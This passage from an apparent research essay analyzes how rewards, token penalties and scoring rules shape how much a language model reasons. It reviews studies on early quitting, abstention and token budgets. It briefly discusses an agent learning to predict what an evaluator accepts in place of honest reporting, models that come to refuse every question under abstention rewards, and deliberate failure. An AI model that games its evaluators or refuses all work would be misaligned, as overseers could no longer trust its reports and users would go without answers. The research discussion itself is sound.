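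If the developer subtracts a price $\lambda$ for each token, the best length $n$ maximizes $V(p(n))-\lambda n$. At that point, one more token adds exactly its price to the expected reward:

$$V'(p)\,p'(n)=\lambda.$$

Suppose that $n$ tokens of reasoning bring the success probability to $m(1-e^{-n/1000})$, where $m$ is the highest the model can reach on that question, and that each token costs 0.0001. The best lengths, with the resulting success probabilities in brackets, are:

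| Highest reachable success probability | Binary reward | RLCR | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,251 tokens (0.85) | 2,833 tokens (0.89) | 3,638 tokens (0.93) |
| 0.60 | 1,792 tokens (0.50) | 1,792 tokens (0.50) | none |
| 0.30 | 1,099 tokens (0.20) | none | none |

Under the binary reward, all three questions are worth some thought. Under RLCR, the hardest question isn't worth starting, because a success probability of 0.2 yields only 0.04, less than the token penalty of 0.11. Of the three rewards, the threshold reward leads to the most thought on the easiest question, but none on the other two.

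The scale of the reward now matters. If the developer tripled every RLCR reward and left the token penalty unchanged, the hardest question would justify about 1,400 tokens. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives a formula for the economic version of this problem. If effort carries a penalty $c$ and reveals the truth with probability $r$, the range of scores must be at least $2c/r$ to make the effort worthwhile. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.1, so a one-in-four chance of settling a question requires a range of 0.8. If the question starts at even odds, a threshold reward needs twice that range, because it can't be positive when the answer is wrong.

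A KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, makes the reward's scale matter in the same way, because the reward has to outweigh the penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* omits this penalty so that the scoring rule alone determines what training maximizes.

All of these calculations can fail to hold under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in a group states a confidence of 0.1, RLCR gives a reward of 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. The division scales up this small difference so that the advantages match those of the binary reward. RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions should therefore do more harm under algorithms that skip the division, or when stated confidences vary so much that they affect the reward more than correctness does.

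The division also magnifies per-token penalties. Suppose every response to a question is right, and half of them use 1,000 tokens while the other half use 1,100. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the advantages are +1 and −1. A group split evenly between right and wrong answers would have the same advantages under the binary reward. A penalty 100 times smaller would also give the same advantages. Even a tiny penalty therefore strongly favors shorter responses, both on questions that the model always gets right, where brevity is useful, and on questions that it always gets wrong, where longer reasoning might have been the only way to improve.

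### Quitting partway through reasoning

A model can also stop reasoning when it is unlikely to reach the right answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule in which a small added network uses the language model's internal state at every token to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. Generation stops if the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining.

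They prove that with exact estimates this rule never earns less on average than finishing every response, because it stops and takes the abstention reward only when the expected reward for finishing is lower. It also does at least as well as deciding from the question alone.

A model following the rule can still abstain too soon, because the rule doesn't account for the option of abstaining later. Suppose abstaining earns 0.4 and the current success probability is 0.3, but the next reasoning step will raise it to 0.9 with probability 1/3 and lower it to 0 otherwise. Under the rule, the model abstains now and earns 0.4. If it took the step and abstained only when the success probability fell to 0, it would earn 0.57 on average.

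Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. Their proof that the rule beats abstaining at a fixed later position assumes that low estimates don't recover before that position. They prove that the rule is optimal only when no other policy for writing answers could get a higher reward than the language model does. In their setup the reward depends only on the text, so such a model would write a correct answer whenever one existed and would seldom need to quit.

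Their reward also doesn't penalize tokens, although saving computation is one of their aims. Without a penalty, and with exact estimates, a model loses nothing by reasoning to the end and then deciding whether to abstain, so quitting early makes sense only when the reward penalizes tokens. In the example, waiting is worth 0.17, so with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the model should continue if the next step takes fewer than about 1,700 tokens.

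The rule worked well in their experiments. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3-mini solves 16 percent. When the rule withheld 90 percent of its responses, 64 percent of the rest were right, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves 43 percent, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. But withholding so many responses also removed most of Phi-3-mini's right answers, leaving about six per 100 problems instead of 16.

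On average, generation stopped in the first half of the response. The rule saved 92 to 95 percent as many tokens as abstaining before the model wrote anything, when both methods withheld 90 percent of responses. When both withheld 10 percent, it saved 63 to 86 percent as many. Davidov and colleagues did not retrain the language models, so the models had no chance to learn to fail deliberately, and the experiment can't show whether a threshold reward would make a model reason longer on promising attempts.

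### One kink for many questions

The optimal scoring rule that Li and colleagues derived is V-shaped, with its kink at the prior. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the prior is the success probability before the extra thought. Under a threshold reward with a kink at 0.75, a check that moves the success probability from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1 adds nothing to the expected reward, while one that moves it from 0.8 to either 0.95 or 0.65 adds 0.20. With the kink at 0.3, the first check adds 0.14 and the second adds nothing.

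The right place for the kink changes as the model trains. A question that the model answers correctly 30 percent of the time at first may later be one it answers correctly 80 percent of the time. A kink left at 0.3 would then act like the binary reward and would not reward most checks.

A developer could also move the kink, using the share of correct responses in each GRPO group to estimate the success probability. With 16 responses and a true rate of 0.3, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.11. It is also an average over answers to the question, and the model may have good reason to trust a particular answer more or less than usual. In the closest experiment, Arora and colleagues tried to keep the abstention credit just below the current success rate, with discouraging results.

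The prior may also be the wrong place for the kink when the model thinks in many steps. Li and Libgober showed that moving the kink away from the prior can keep a forecaster searching for longer, and a long chain of reasoning is more like that search than like a single decision about whether to work.

A curve that bends everywhere removes the need to choose where to put a kink. Chen and Yu's paper, now titled *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), gives the example of a teacher who needs one rule to make every student grade assignments carefully, although some students learn more than others from careful reading. A training set of mixed difficulty poses a similar problem. RLCR's constant curvature gives some reward for checking at every success probability, though less than a well-placed kink would. But the quadratic rule's worst-case guarantees cover only checking,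 not solving, for which RLCR gives very little reward on the hardest questions.

### Announced rewards and trained behavior

In economic models, forecasters know how they will be paid and adjust their effort accordingly, while a reward in reinforcement learning works only by making some of the model's sampled behavior more common. If a model never tries a second method on a hard problem, training has no successful second attempts to reinforce, however large the reward for them would be. Stating the reward in the prompt is a different intervention, and so far models respond to it weakly.

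In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised money to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model 20 times on each of eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a grid. Offering pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did telling the model to behave like a human participant. But the test left little room for an effect. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, including their reasoning, and those with adjustable reasoning already had it set to high. Every model also got the addition task right every time without being offered money.

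*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether models direct their thinking to where it adds the most points. Seven reasoning models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with the points for each problem visible and one token budget for the whole exam. The shared budget acts like the price in the token-price example, because a token used on one problem isn't available for another. If the success probability also grows as in that example, a problem worth twice as many points should get about 690 more tokens than an otherwise identical one.

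The models barely responded to the points. The correlations below run from −1 to 1. Those for position and difficulty each control for the other:

| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and ran short of tokens for the later ones. In exams of 20, the five smaller open models did substantial work on only 40 percent of the problems. When the easiest problems were worth the most points, moving the hardest ones to the front lowered the scores of the two strongest models, both previews of DeepSeek-V4, by 16 to 19 percentage points. In one set of 10-problem exams, the models used 32 percent of all reasoning tokens on problems that the same model had failed when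 it could use up to 40,960 tokens on that problem alone.

When asked to plan their budget, the models spread tokens more evenly across problems but didn't direct them toward the valuable ones. On 20-problem exams, splitting the budget equally and posing each problem separately beat the models' own allocation by five points on average. Part of that gain may have come from removing the distraction of the other problems.

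Fan and colleagues only roughly estimated the tokens spent on each problem, using the question numbers in the reasoning. More importantly, no one had trained these models on the announced points. The models' failure shows that stating a reward is not enough, but training on it might still work. Fan and colleagues mention *ROI-Reasoning*, which trains models to solve or skip problems under a shared budget, though in a fixed order.

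A proper scoring rule makes an honest report the best one for an agent that wants a high score, as a forecaster paid by score does. Training a model on the same rule doesn't guarantee honesty, even when the training succeeds, because many different policies can earn the same score on the training questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for questions whose answers the developers can't observe. It proves that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to predict what an evaluator would accept.

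The theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest. It doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, but the same ambiguity affects effort. A model that thinks longer when thinking helps could earn the same rewards as one that thinks longer when a problem looks like the hard ones in its training set, until the questions change.

### Token counts in training experiments

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's responses were nearly three times as long as the binary-reward model's, but most of the extra length was the written analysis that the prompt asks for, so the difference is weak evidence that a scoring rule produces effort. Excluding the analysis, the RLCR model averaged 179 tokens on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 142 for the binary-reward model. Damani and colleagues did not penalize token use or test whether the model used the extra tokens on the questions where they helped most.

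The analysis comes after the answer, so it serves almost entirely to check the answer, and the results are consistent with this. Adding the analysis to the RLCR model changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point but lowered the mean Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21. These changes raise the average RLCR reward by about 0.024 for 136 extra tokens, so with a penalty above roughly 0.0002 per token, the model would earn more reward by dropping the analysis. This estimate is rough because the published Brier scores have only two decimals. Under the binary reward, the analysis did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA, so any token penalty would discourage it.

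Token counts are also a poor measure of useful effort. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) compared response length with accuracy for eight model variants on four difficult benchmarks and found that longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because harder questions may lead to both. The paper's alternative measure is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction is still changing in its last layers. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, though one measure based on the model's confidence reached 0.61.

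Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, did put a price on reasoning. Many of their training questions couldn't be answered, often because a necessary fact was missing. Before training, the models typically noticed the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Their reward, called SURE, is

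$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,e,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention, and $e$ is the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first notices missing information. A second language model locates that point. They compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also charged 0.0001 for each token above a minimum length. Averaged over four models:

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy, answerable questions |
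|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and token price | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened reasoning by 44 percent on average and improved abstention by 14.7 percent. However, all three rewards improved abstention, including the one that ignored length. SURE's clearest benefit is that it removed wasted reasoning while hurting accuracy less than a flat length penalty did.

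The flat per-token penalty did about as much damage as expected, since cutting 780 tokens from an answer raises the reward by up to 0.078, nearly as much as a nine-point gain in accuracy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may have added to the pressure to shorten answers on questions that the models always answered correctly. The penalty also made the models less responsive to prompts. When a prompt stressed the importance of the task and asked for detailed reasoning, they added only about 100 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with about 350 for the models trained with SURE.

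SURE is not a scoring rule, because the model states no confidence and the question alone determines whether abstaining is correct. Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no experiment that trains a language model with a scoring rule chosen to maximize effort, though one may have appeared elsewhere. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* comes close in design, because it changed only the reward and kept the starting model, data and number of training steps fixed. It did only one training run for each of its five rewards, so chance could explain small differences in their results.

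Experiments with abstention rewards are the closest substitute for a direct test, since a threshold reward is a V-shaped rule with just enough reward for correctness. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on such a reward sometimes produced a model that always refused to answer, which is the opposite of more effort. A direct test would compare several rewards with the same range and the same penalty per token, measuring how much computation the model uses at each level of difficulty and what it gains from it.

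### Contracts with providers who pay for computation

A company that runs a language model for customers pays for inference and seeks profit, so economic theory applies much more directly to the company than to the model.

Customers usually pay a fixed price per token, so a provider can secretly answer with a cheaper model and keep the difference. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose paying according to the quality of the response, as judged by an automatic test.

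Suppose a strong model passes the test 80 percent of the time and costs the provider 3 cents per response, while a weak one passes 60 percent of the time and costs 1 cent. If the customer pays $B$ for each pass and nothing for a failure, using the strong model earns the provider $0.2B$ more and costs 2 cents more, so $B$ must be at least 10 cents for the provider to use it. At 10 cents per pass, the customer pays 8 cents on average for a response that costs 3, because the test distinguishes the two models poorly. If the weak model passed only 20 percent of the time, a payment of about 3.3 cents would make the strong model the better choice, but the provider would need 3.75 cents to cover its costs.

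Customers seldom know a provider's costs. Saig and colleagues therefore design contracts that work for any costs, as long as the gap in cost between the best model and the cheapest stays within a known limit. They prove that the best such contracts correspond to the best statistical tests for telling the best model's output from that of the weaker ones. In their calculations with benchmark data, this protection made the contracts only slightly more expensive. When a language model graded the responses on a scale, the best contract that never paid less for a better grade had three levels: nothing for poor work, a standard payment, and a bonus for exceptional work.

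Pricing by the token can also produce too much computation. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers who charge for reasoning gain from adding more of it, even when it hardly improves the answer. The paper proposes an auction in which each provider bids a price and an expected quality. The customer's payment depends on how much more value the winner provides than the runner-up, so padding the reasoning no longer raises the bill by itself. The paper illustrates the mechanism on mathematics and science benchmarks, using Llama models, Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

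Neither remedy changes what the model learned in training. A provider paid for quality may run a better model or allow it more tokens, but the model will use those tokens in whatever way its training reinforced.
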